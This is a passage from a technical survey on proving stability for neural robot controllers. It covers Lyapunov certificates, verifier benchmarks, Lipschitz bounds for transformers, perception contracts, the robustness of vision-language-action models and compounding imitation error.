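The hand proof stopped at 0.1 because the pieces have to shrink in proportion to their distance from the target. Below saturation, the interval bound on a piece from l to h is negative only if h is less than 1.5 times l. Going from 0.1 down to 0.001 takes 12 more pieces, and no finite number reaches zero. Better bounds don't remove the difficulty, because dx/dt is zero at the target. No valid bound on a piece that contains the target can therefore be strictly negative.

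One answer is to prove a weaker property. Li and colleagues prove only that trajectories enter the set V ≤ c₁ and stay in it. This set fills less than 0.1 percent of the certified region in the systems they verified. That is probably good enough for a drone that is allowed to hover a millimetre from its target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood and point out that their proof therefore doesn't establish asymptotic stability.

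A separate argument can also close the gap. In the running example this is easy, because the loop is exactly dx/dt = -x for |x| ≤ 1/3. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) does the equivalent for curved systems. It replaces the loop near the target with its best linear approximation, finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for that approximation, and bounds how much the neglected curvature could offset the function's decrease. This gives a radius within which the quadratic function guarantees convergence. If that radius is larger than the zone dReal left out, by a margin that depends on the function's shape, the two proofs join up. For a magnetically levitated iron ball, the zone had a radius of 0.04 in scaled units and the argument allowed up to 0.062. However, the curvature estimate is the largest value over many sampled points, and the true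 maximum could be higher, so this part of the certificate is less rigorous than the part dReal checked.

### Training a network that can pass

An ordinary trained controller will usually fail these checks somewhere, so researchers build the checks into training. In counterexample-guided training, a fast search looks for states where V does not decrease. It starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. Training then adjusts the controller and V to remove the violations, and the search begins again.

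In the running example, let training adjust the gain k in u = -kx. If k is 1.9, the search finds the counterexample x = 0.2, where dx/dt = 0.4 - 0.38 = 0.02. Training raises k until it passes 2 and no counterexamples remain. It might stop at k = 2.1. That loop is stable by only a small margin, which makes it harder to verify with intervals. The bound is now negative only if h is less than 1.05 times l, so each piece must be shorter than 5 percent of l, and the range from 0.1 to 0.45 takes 31 pieces instead of five.

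Certified training penalises the verifier's bound instead of the violation at single states. On the piece from 0.20 to 0.29, the interval bound is 0.58 - 0.2k, so training pushes k above 2.9. Certified training is possible for a large network because the bounds in α,β-CROWN are differentiable, as the tutorial by Li and colleagues notes, so training can follow their gradient. The resulting controller is easier to verify but applies stronger control than stability alone requires.

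Both methods need a reasonable starting point. The older work usually started from a linear controller designed by textbook methods, which tends to confine the certified region to the neighbourhood where that controller is good. Li and colleagues start from a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. The integral of the squared deviation over the whole future, which served earlier as a Lyapunov function, becomes infinite at the edge of the region of attraction. Applying the function tanh compresses it:

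W(x₀) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ |x(t)|^p dt), where x(0) = x₀.

W is zero at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the region. Training V to resemble W gives a running estimate of where the edge lies, so the program can draw training states from both sides of it. Random sampling would mostly miss the region. For the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving back and forth, the final region found filled less than 1 percent of the training box.

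An ablation on the cart-pole tested how much each ingredient contributed. The first stage alone produced controllers that passed every test on sampled trajectories but failed the formal check every time. Counterexample-guided training alone failed both, and so did the two stages with random sampling. The full procedure passed both in all five runs. A controller can therefore pass every test on sampled trajectories even when its V is unusable as a proof.

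If the search during verification finds a counterexample near the edge of the claimed region, the program lowers c₂ to exclude it and continues, since everything it has already proved remains true for a smaller region. Suppose the claimed region in the running example is |x| ≤ 0.55. The search might find a counterexample at x = 0.52, where V is 0.2704, so the program lowers c₂ to just below that value. Further counterexamples bring c₂ below 0.25, the true limit. Earlier programs found the right level by restarting the whole verification with each new guess.

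A stability guarantee fails unless the controller outputs exactly the right push at the target, because otherwise the target is not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues build this condition into their controller by subtracting the network's own output at the target. They also tested controllers published with a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab. The one for the double integrator, a mass on a frictionless track, output a push of 0.3733 at the target instead of zero. A mass placed at rest on the target would start to move, so the claimed guarantee could not hold.

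### How far the proofs reach

The verification times that Li and colleagues report for continuous-time systems, in seconds, are these:

| System | Numbers in the state | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 | 3.9 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 | 3.6 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 | 3.9 |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 114 | 3.8 |
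| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 142 | 3.7 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 76,443 |
| Planar quadrotor, invariance of one set only | 6 | none reported | 209,504 |

In two dimensions, the better bounds cut the running time from minutes or hours to seconds. Adding two more dimensions raised it about 20,000-fold, to 21 hours.

Li and colleagues could not complete the full proof for the planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They proved only that the set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant. The verifier had to check only the thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, because any trajectory leaving the set must pass through it. Even this check took 58 hours, and the result doesn't rule out the drone circling inside the set forever without settling. A strong search found no counterexamples in the rest of the claimed region, which is encouraging but not a proof.

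They also trained a controller for a three-dimensional quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state, but have no formal proof for it. More than a million simulated trajectories from the claimed region all converged, yet longer searches often still found states where V fails to decrease. Both results are possible because V can rise briefly on a trajectory that eventually converges, but the second means that this V is not a Lyapunov function on the whole region.

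The controllers seem very good. The cart-pole region has about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one in the comparison, which came from a certified-training method that succeeded in only one of five runs. The planar quadrotor region has about 150,000 times the volume of the earlier one, but the evidence for it is a failed search for counterexamples, which is weaker support than the earlier region has.

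### Proofs for controllers that act in steps

A digital controller acts at intervals, and many proofs also model the plant in discrete steps. The condition becomes V(xₜ₊₁) < V(xₜ), where xₜ₊₁ is the state one step later. The verifier can check this by evaluating V twice and subtracting, without computing the gradient of V, so it has fewer products to bound. This is partly why discrete-time proofs reached six dimensions earlier. Yang, Dai and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to a pendulum, a path-tracking vehicle and the planar quadrotor in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024).

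The paper also covers output feedback, in which the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates the missing quantities. The proof has to cover the estimation error as well as the state of the plant, which can double the number of dimensions. This was an important step toward robots that have to infer where things are, but the sensor readings in such proofs are a known function of a short list of numbers, unlike a camera image.

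Ledesma Martin and Pauli recently tried six forms for V, including plain networks, networks that are convex by construction, and PLNets, whose values always lie between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. A PLNet is therefore positive wherever V must be, so only the decrease condition needs proof. The verifier divides the box into cells and gives each ReLU a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on, unless the interval bounds already determine this. After a successful proof, it tries to extend the region ring by ring without retraining.

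On the pendulum, the average certified area after extension was 821 with the PLNet and 324 with a simple quadratic function. The quadratic did better on path tracking, averaging 56 against the PLNet's 24. A more flexible V isn't always better, so it would be sensible to try the quadratic first. Training, proof and extension together took one to six minutes on average on a desktop processor. Both systems have only two state variables, and each controller has 177 parameters.

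These proofs cover the discretised model, in which the state moves in a straight line for 0.05 seconds at a time. Claiming stability for the physical pendulum would require a separate bound on the difference between the model and the pendulum.

### Letting V rise for a few steps

Another approach is to relax the condition, since V may rise briefly even in a stable loop. Suppose a loop turns the state (a, b) into (2b, a/4). After two steps the state is (a/2, b/2), so the loop converges. But if the state starts at (0, 1), V = a² + b² goes from 1 to 4 and then to 0.25, so the ordinary condition fails at the first step. Meeting that condition requires finding a different function, such as a² + 8b², which decreases at every step.

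A generalised Lyapunov function only has to decrease on average over the next M steps. In the form used by Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, the requirement is

(1/M) (σ₁V(x₁) + ... + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x₀),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states. The weights σ may not be negative and must average at least 1, and they may depend on x₀. For the example above, M = 2 with weights 0 and 2 is enough, because V after two steps is a quarter of its starting value.

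The idea suits reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a policy by trial and error to minimise a total cost. Most such methods also train a value function, an estimate of the future cost from each state, which is a natural first guess for V. However, the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later costs count less, can make this guess fail. With a small γ, the best policy may let the state drift away because the resulting cost comes late.

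Long and colleagues show the effect on the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), a discrete-time analogue of the running example, with cost x² + u² at each step. The optimal policy is stable exactly when γ is above 1/3, but a standard method, which adds a correction term to the value function, can prove stability only for γ above 0.809. Looking two steps ahead lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

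For neural policies, Long and colleagues add a trainable correction to the value function and let another network choose the weights. One test used a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to gather momentum. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for policies from three training methods. For a cart-pole that swings its pole up from below, it held at all 1,000,000 sampled states for policies from two methods. The word "certifying" in the paper's title overstates these results, because nobody checked the states between the samples. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying such policies together with learned weights is still too hard for existing tools.

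Formal proofs do exist for controllers trained jointly with V, using fixed weights and horizons of up to three steps. The largest system is again the planar quadrotor, with six state variables. The longer horizon roughly doubled the certified volume for the pendulum, from 43 to 90, but added only about a tenth for the quadrotor, from 103 to 114, and verification took longer. The guarantee is also weaker, because the certified set is no longer forward invariant and a trajectory may leave it before returning and converging. If there are unsafe states just outside the set, ruling them out would require a separate safety argument.

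### What every such proof takes as given

All of these proofs start from equations for the plant. Hu and colleagues come closest to doing without them. They estimate the plant from recorded data, using as few as 50 samples, and in their pendulum example the proof covers every model consistent with the data and a stated noise limit. But they have to supply a list of the terms that may appear in the equations, such as the sine of the pendulum's angle, and the data determine only the coefficients. Nobody has such a list for a crumpled shirt. Their largest systems, the levitated ball and the chaotic Lorenz equations, have three state variables. More data didn't always help, because their noise limit grows with the number of samples, which made the robust condition harder to satisfy.

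The proofs also require a state with few variables, which the controller either receives directly or reconstructs from a few known measurements. The policy must be a fixed function without random sampling. Any change to the weights, such as fine-tuning, requires a new proof, which takes a few seconds for a two-dimensional system but another 21 hours for the cart-pole controller.

In principle, the same method could be applied to a foundation model. The tutorial by Li and colleagues lists transformers, which most foundation models use, among the functions that a computation graph can represent. However, the controllers that Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified are millions of times smaller than π0.7's action generator. A graph of the full loop would also need the missing formula for the camera, which would have to output 150,528 pixel values.

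## Cameras, language and the pretrained backbone

The backbone holds about 4 billion of π0.7's 4.9 billion parameters and sits between the camera and the rest of the loop. The proofs for small controllers rely on a formula, and no such formula is available for the backbone. For a stability proof, it would be enough to know how far the backbone's output can move when its input changes a little, because engineers could then treat that movement as the disturbance d. The Lipschitz constant L gives this limit. If the input is off by at most δ, the output is off by at most Lδ.

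### Attention has no global bound

Most foundation models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as word fragments or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its central operation, self-attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weights depend on dot products between tokens. In the simplest version, every token is a single number, and the weight of token j in the average for token i is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ).

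If three tokens have the values 0, 10 and -10, all the products for the first token are zero, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. Changing that token from 0 to 0.1 moves the average to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change. With the values 0, 100 and -100, a change of 0.01 moves the average to 57.5, or 5,750 times the change. For the values 0, r and -r, the slope at zero is (2r² + 1)/3, which grows without bound as r increases.

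Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, proved this for the multi-head version that transformers use. When one token is zero, part of the derivative grows with the variance of the other tokens, which is unbounded.

Pixel values are limited, so an engineer can look for a bound that holds only on a restricted set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports that Castin and colleagues derived such a bound in 2024, showing that attention is Lipschitz when the inputs stay within a ball of radius r. Such bounds grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Some of this growth is unavoidable. In the three-token example, any valid bound for values up to r must be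 at least (2r² + 1)/3, so doubling the range roughly quadruples this minimum. The number of tokens matters because one token can influence the output at every position.

### Why multiplying layer bounds fails

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer's constant and multiply. The product is always a valid bound, but it assumes that every layer magnifies a change in its input as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer magnifies most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2. A stack of 40 layers alternating in this way returns its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1, but the product of the bounds is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

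Residual connections in transformers make this worse because they add the output of each block of layers to the block's input. Even if a block doesn't magnify changes in its input, the bound for the sum is 2, so the product of these bounds doubles with every block.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build transformers that avoid the problem. They replaced the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average that is mostly the old value plus a small share of the block's output. They also scaled down the dot products in attention and removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside the network. After every training step they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input. A program can then compute a Lipschitz bound for the whole network in two passes. The first pass bounds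 the size of the numbers in each layer, and the second uses those sizes to bound the Lipschitz constant, because the bound for attention depends on them.

They tested the method on a text model with 145 million parameters, which predicts the next token of internet text:

| Stretch allowed per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound for the network | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
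| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unlimited (standard model) | None | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10 would be useful in a stability proof, but it predicts barely half as many tokens correctly as the standard model. The model that matches the standard one needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless because it allows an input error of one part in a billion to cause an output error of up to 10²⁵⁵.

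The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, so the network seems to operate far from the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues note that there are tighter ways of combining layers, which they did not try. Small models also did much better. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and a lower prediction error than a published baseline, although that baseline may have been poorly tuned. Keeping the bound small seems to be harder with deeper models and harder data, and a VLA involves both.

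### What the verifiers can handle

A verifier avoids some of this looseness because it bounds the network on one set of inputs and can split that set. The best public measure of what verifiers can do is an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on the same problems, using equally priced hardware.

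The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems were to determine whether an attacker could change the predicted class by slightly altering the image, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 pixel values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties. π0.7 is about 35 times larger than VGG-16.

The dedicated transformer problems used two vision transformers with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. π0.7 is about 64,000 times larger than the bigger one. The networks had two or three layers and classified images of 32 by 32 pixels with about 60 percent accuracy. The task was to prove that the class could not change if every pixel value moved by up to 1/255 of the full range, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. α,β-CROWN proved this in 123 of the 200 cases.

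Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. This may be real progress, but the problem set is not enough to confirm it. Its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored well. On other problems, the organisers gave ACT ten penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 uses operations with tight linear bounds, while attention multiplies varying quantities and then applies exponentials. Such multiplications already slowed the proofs for small controllers. A VLA has this difficulty in every attention layer, as well as far more parameters.

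Language models are also difficult to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the next token from GPT-2, a 2019 text model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when its input changes by up to 0.002. With a safety multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54 percent of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a multiplier of 2.0, it certified 40 percent, and tests of 450 combinations of sample and size of change, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, found no wrong certificates. These tests support the choice of multiplier but don't prove that every certificate is correct. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that tools that do give proofs at this scale are usually sound but incomplete, which means that any property they prove does hold, but they may fail to prove some properties that hold.

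Training a network to be verifiable helps, but it often lowers accuracy. In the competition, one convolutional network trained this way classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify the answer under small pixel changes for only 66 percent. When the allowed change was four times larger, a network of the same design classified 57 percent correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35 percent.

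Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported, including the winner, which gave one. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that an independent program can check. For a robot certificate, such proofs seem worth the extra computing time.

### Small pixel changes are the wrong set

Even if a verifier could handle the whole backbone, it would still need a set of images to check. The set of all images within one brightness step per pixel of a given image leaves out images that a robot routinely sees. Switching on a lamp can change most pixels by 50 steps. Shifting the camera sideways by one pixel can change pixels along a sharp edge from black to white, the largest change possible, even though nothing in the scene has moved.

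The set is also full of images that no robot will encounter. Each of the 150,528 numbers has three allowed values, so the number of images in the set has more than 71,000 digits. Nearly all of them are the original picture with some pattern of faint noise. A proof over this set is useful against sensor noise or a malicious attack on the pixels, but it doesn't show that the robot will recognise the same cup when the camera is 5 centimetres further left.

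Enlarging the set to include the lamp's effect doesn't solve the problem, because the larger set would allow every pixel to change by 50 steps independently, and some of those images could show a different object. The property would then rightly be false. The engineer wants the set of images that a camera could record from the stated positions under the stated conditions, and defining that set requires a model of the camera.

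### Proofs with a model of the camera

One approach is to train a second network to produce the images. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene, and outputs a plausible camera image. They connected the generator to the controller to form a network with four inputs instead of one for every pixel, which tools for small systems can analyse. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it toward the centre for every image the generator can produce.

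The last condition matters most. If the generator never learned to produce images of wet tarmac, the proof doesn't cover wet tarmac. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how much of the range of plausible images their generator covers. That measurement is separate from the proof, and the claim about the real aircraft depends on both.

Verifiers can now handle this network easily. The 2026 competition included a version with 203,000 parameters and 60 claims that its output stays close to a simple linear rule in a given region. Nine tools settled all 60, proving 59 and refuting one. Replacing the network with linear rules plus a known error makes the closed loop much easier to analyse, but these 60 results alone don't prove anything about the loop.

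In a related set of problems, closer to driving, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate is about right across a range of distances and backgrounds. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Of 21 problems, the two best tools proved eight, showed 12 to be false by finding counterexamples, and left one open. Large networks are clearly more manageable when they have few inputs.

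Geometry can replace the learned generator if someone has measured the scene. The competition's MetaRoom problems use a dense three-dimensional scan of a room, from which a program computes the image for any camera position. Tools then try to prove that a classifier still labels the object correctly when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres along one axis or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A gripper camera moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 2 millimetres in a fiftieth of a second, 200 times the distance tested. The problems also replace the single camera movement with separate limits for each pixel, which lets back in many images that no movement would produce.

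### A contract for perception

The second approach avoids modelling images by treating the camera and the network together as a position sensor and assuming a limit on its error. Under a perception contract, for example, the position estimate is wrong by at most e whenever the robot is in a given region and given conditions hold.

The running example without the motor limit shows what such a contract gives. Let the network report x + w, where w is its error and |w| ≤ e. The controller can use only the report, so u = -3(x + w), and the loop becomes

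dx/dt = 2x - 3(x + w) = -x - 3w.

This is the earlier loop with a disturbance of at most 3e, so

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| exp(-t) + 3e.

If the camera's error is at most e, the state ends up within 3e of the target. For example, a camera accurate to 0.01 gives a final deviation of at most 0.03. The bound can't be improved, because a constant error of -e makes the state settle exactly 3e from the target.

The factor of 3 comes from the controller and the plant, and an engineer can change it. If u is -k times the estimate, the factor is k/(k - 2). A gain of k = 10 reduces it to 1.25, and a gain of 2.1 raises it to 21. No gain brings it down to 1, because a controller of this form can't hold the plant more accurately than it can estimate the plant's state. Higher gains also require more force, which real motors may not be able to deliver.

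The contract has to hold wherever the loop can go, but the loop stays in the tested region partly because the contract holds. Suppose testers measured e only for |x| ≤ 1. At x = 1, the worst case is dx/dt = -1 + 3e. If e is below 1/3, this is negative, so a state that starts in the region stays there and the contract continues to apply. If e is 0.4, the state can leave at a rate of 0.2, and the contract doesn't cover the camera outside the region.

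Dean and colleagues worked out this argument for known linear plants in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020). They sample the region densely, measure the perception error at the samples, and assume that both the camera and the network change smoothly between them. This gives an error bound over the region, which they use to design a controller that keeps the plant inside that region. The smoothness assumption requires a Lipschitz constant for the perception network and another for how quickly the image changes as the robot moves. The assumption fails when an object suddenly emerges from behind another.

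Sayan Mitra and colleagues ask which errors the controller can tolerate. In the running example, V = x² decreases whenever the error is smaller than a third of the distance to the target. The camera's error must therefore stay below 0.3 at x = 0.9, but below 0.01 at x = 0.03. If the error is always 20 percent of the distance, the state still converges to zero. A 40 percent error can make it diverge. For example, if the network always reports 0.6x, then u = -1.8x and dx/dt = 0.2x, so the deviation grows. Mitra's group learns such tolerances from a finite set of images and has applied them to a lane-keeping vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. Unlike a single error bound for the whole region, these tolerances show the engineer where accuracy matters.

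In both versions, a theorem relates the error bound to the final deviation, while the error bound comes from measurement. Repeated trials can give a statistical limit on e, but only for the conditions tested.

The theorem is still valid in new conditions, but its premise about the error e is false. If e was 0.02 under the laboratory lamps and low evening sun raises it to 0.2, the guaranteed distance grows from 0.06 to 0.6. If the network mistakes a similar object 0.5 away for the right one, the error is a constant 0.5 and the state settles 1.5 from the target. The motion looks steady, so a monitor that checks only for oscillation would miss the error. If the network fails to detect the object and always outputs zero, the controller applies no push and the deviation grows as it would without control.

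All of this is harder to apply to a VLA, which normally maps images to actions without outputting a position that a tester could compare with the true one. There is no agreed way to convert its internal features to metres. An engineer can add a separate position estimator and write a contract for it, but that contract covers the estimator and not the backbone.

### What changed scenes do to today's models

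Tests of whole VLAs show how much success can depend on the stated conditions. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) changed the appearance of scenes in LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tabletop tasks, but left the tasks unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open VLA, succeeded in 98 of 100 trials in the original scenes and in 65 when clutter surrounded the work area. A band of noise in the margin of the scene reduced its success from 97 to 51. A change of lighting had a smaller effect on π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, whose success fell from 98 to 89.

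None of these changes moved the object the robot had to pick up, and a person would hardly notice some of them. They also differ in kind from a slightly larger e, and a success rate can't be used to tell whether the arm missed by a centimetre or reached for the wrong thing.

Liu and colleagues also built a correction layer that compares the model's action on the real image with its action on a cleaned-up copy. On one task with a changed visual style, it raised success from 42 to 70 percent, but this result provides no bound for untested styles.

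### Instructions have no useful distance

A small change can be roughly defined for an image, but not for an instruction. "Put the yellow mug in the microwave" and "place the yellow mug into the microwave" differ in two words and ask for the same thing. "Put the bowl in the open drawer" and "put the bowl in the closed drawer" differ in only one word, but the second requires the robot to open the drawer first. Counting changed words therefore treats the first pair as less similar than the second, when it is more similar. A Lipschitz constant compares a change in output with a change in input, so it is of little use without a sensible way to measure changes in the input.

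One could define the distance between two instructions as the difference between their correct actions, but computing it would require knowing the correct action for every instruction, which the model is supposed to supply.

Another option is to use a language model that turns each sentence into a point in space, as the competition's safeNLP problems do for a simple text classifier with about 4,000 parameters. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all their points. The verifier then had to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It did so for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, so they don't necessarily show that the classifier fails on real text. The 418 proofs don't cover rewordings that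 land outside their box or the language model that places the points.

For VLAs the available evidence is again measured. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, reworded the instructions for ten-odd kinds of manipulation in LIBERO's goal-directed suite while keeping each task the same. The success rates of π0 and π0.5 were these:

| Kind of rewording | π0 | π0.5 |
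|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synonyms | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| A distracting phrase added | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| Steps spelled out | 28.4% | 90.6% |
| An irrelevant condition added | 42.4% | 68.6% |
| Objects described indirectly | 7.4% | 30.4% |

The last row replaces object names with descriptions, so that a wine bottle becomes a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". Few people talk like that, so the low score there matters less than the scores in the second and third rows, where the wording is natural. π0.5 handles those two rows well and π0 does not, so newer models may continue to improve. But the improvement came from different training, and no one could have predicted the scores in the other rows from the first.

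When the instruction was deleted, π0 still completed the task in 25 percent of trials across LIBERO and π0.5 in 50 percent, presumably because the scene alone suggested what to do. High success with the original wording is therefore weak evidence that the robot is following the instruction. Liu and colleagues asked for a different object in a familiar scene, such as orange juice where the model had learned to fetch milk. On four such tasks, the model without their correction layer carried out the new instruction in only 2.3 percent of trials.

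Training on many rewordings of the instruction raised π0's average over the five rows from 45 to 67 percent, but left the average for π0.5, which started higher, at about 76. Zhan and colleagues raised π0.5's average by another three points by also strengthening the influence of the instruction relative to the image.

An engineer who needs a guarantee can work around the lack of a distance measure between commands by accepting only a fixed list of commands, each with its own target and tests. This gives up much of a foundation model's appeal, though perhaps less in a factory than in a home. It also separates errors in choosing the target from errors in reaching it. In the running example, suppose the command selects the reference r in the tracking loop dx/dt = -x + r. If the model selects r = 1 when the person meant r = 0, the state converges to the wrong target, 1, but the stability proof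 is still correct.

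## The action generator: imitation error, diffusion and action chunks

After the model has chosen the right target and located every object correctly, it still has to produce the right movements. Developers usually train a VLA's action generator to copy people. An operator steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. The network then learns to output the recorded command for each recorded situation. This method is called behaviour cloning, and the person or program that gave the commands is called the expert.

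### From features to movements

The simplest generators use regression, outputting the action as a list of numbers and training to reduce the distance to the expert's numbers. This goes wrong when good demonstrations differ. If half steer around a vase with a push of -1 and half with a push of +1, the output with the smallest average squared error is 0, which leads straight into the vase.

Other generators learn the whole distribution of demonstrated actions and sample an action from it. Some round each action to a token and predict tokens as a language model does. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps along the score, the direction in which the demonstrated actions become more probable. Flow matching also starts from random numbers and moves them along a learned direction. During training, the program draws random numbers z and a recorded action a, picks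 a point (1 - s)z + sa between them, and trains the network to output the direction a - z at that point. In use, the generator draws fresh random numbers and follows the learned directions from s = 0 to s = 1. In the vase example, negative random numbers end up at -1 and positive ones at +1.

*DS-VLA* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four models that generate actions in different ways. OpenVLA-OFT uses regression, FAST predicts tokens, π0 uses flow matching and GR00T uses diffusion. A generator that takes several steps is harder to verify than one that takes a single pass, because simple bounds multiply across steps as they do across layers. Fixing the random numbers would make π0.7's generator a deterministic function, but that function would still apply its network five times in a row.

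### Low error on recordings, growing error in the loop

Training minimises the average error over the situations in the recordings, but in the loop the network's own actions produce its later inputs. Suppose the expert u = -3x starts every demonstration at x = 0. The state never moves, so every recording contains only x = 0 and u = 0. A network that always outputs 0.001 has an error of 0.001 on these recordings, but in the loop it gives dx/dt = 2x + 0.001. The state reaches 0.2 after three seconds and passes 0.5 within 3.5 seconds, after which a motor limited to |u| ≤ 1 can't bring it back. More recordings of this kind would not help, because u = 0 and u = -3x fit them equally well.

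This growth is called compounding error. It does not occur if the imitation error is at most δ at every state the loop can reach. The error then acts like a bounded disturbance, and without the motor limit the final deviation is at most δ. But a low average error over the recordings does not guarantee this bound. When the expert is human, nobody can write down the correct action for states missing from the recordings.

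Language models have less of this problem because they choose from a finite list of tokens. If a model picks the expert's exact token with probability 99.9 percent at each step, the chance of any departure within 100 steps is at most 10 percent. A network that outputs real numbers almost never matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n samples reduce the average error to 1/n, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding actions to tokens makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can compound in the same way.

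### Two plants that defeat one imitator

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow exponentially even when the plant, unlike the one in the running example, is stable without any control. Their learner receives n recordings of the expert, each H steps long. It must learn from these without the plant's equations, interaction with the plant or further input from the expert.

The analysis requires a strong form of stability called exponential incremental input-to-state stability (incremental stability for short). If two copies of the plant start in different states and receive the same inputs, their states must converge exponentially. If the inputs differ, the effect of each difference must also die out exponentially. Both the plant on its own and the plant controlled by the expert must have this property.

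At the centre of the proof are two plants with a state of two numbers, y and z, and two pushes, v and w. For one choice of the constants, they move as follows:

| | Next y | Next z | Expert's v | Expert's w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 1.4y + 0.6z + v | -0.6y + 0.2z + w | -1.4y - 0.6z | 0.6y |
| Plant 2 | -0.9y + 0.6z + v | 0.2z + w | 0.9y - 0.6z | 0 |

Each plant is stable without control, and each expert brings y to zero and z to a fifth of its value in one step. If the recordings start with y = 0, y stays at zero and the only behaviour recorded is v = -0.6z and w = 0. This is the same for both plants, so the recordings can't show which plant the learner has.

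The learner copies v = -0.6z but has to guess how to respond to y, so its policy is v = ay - 0.6z for some a. On plant 1, each step then multiplies y by 1.4 + a, so a must lie between -2.4 and -0.4 to keep y stable. On plant 2, the factor is a - 0.9, so a must lie between -0.1 and 1.9. No value satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, a = -0.25, makes y grow in magnitude by 15 percent per step on either plant, and an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Ignoring y (a = 0) fails on plant 1, which is stable on its own only because y and z act on each other, and copying the expert cancels the effect of z on y.

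The full construction also needs a source for the first small error in y. Half of the recordings therefore start in another region, where the expert brings the state to zero with a curved function that the learner can estimate only approximately. The best achievable error on the expert's states is of order ε = n^(-s/k), where k is the number of inputs to that function and s measures its smoothness. In the loop, every simple learner has an error of at least

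C · min(1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²))

on some plant in the family. C is a constant, and L and M limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy. A simple policy here is one that depends smoothly on the present state alone, possibly with added noise whose distribution is the same in every state.

The factor 1.05^H is about 131 after 100 steps. If ε = 1/n, offsetting that growth would take about 131 times as many recordings. The result does not depend on the training method, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data and a known cost. But it is a worst-case statement about a constructed family and doesn't predict that a particular robot will fail. It also depends on the learner not knowing the plant. A designer who knew the plant's equations could keep only the policies that stabilise it.

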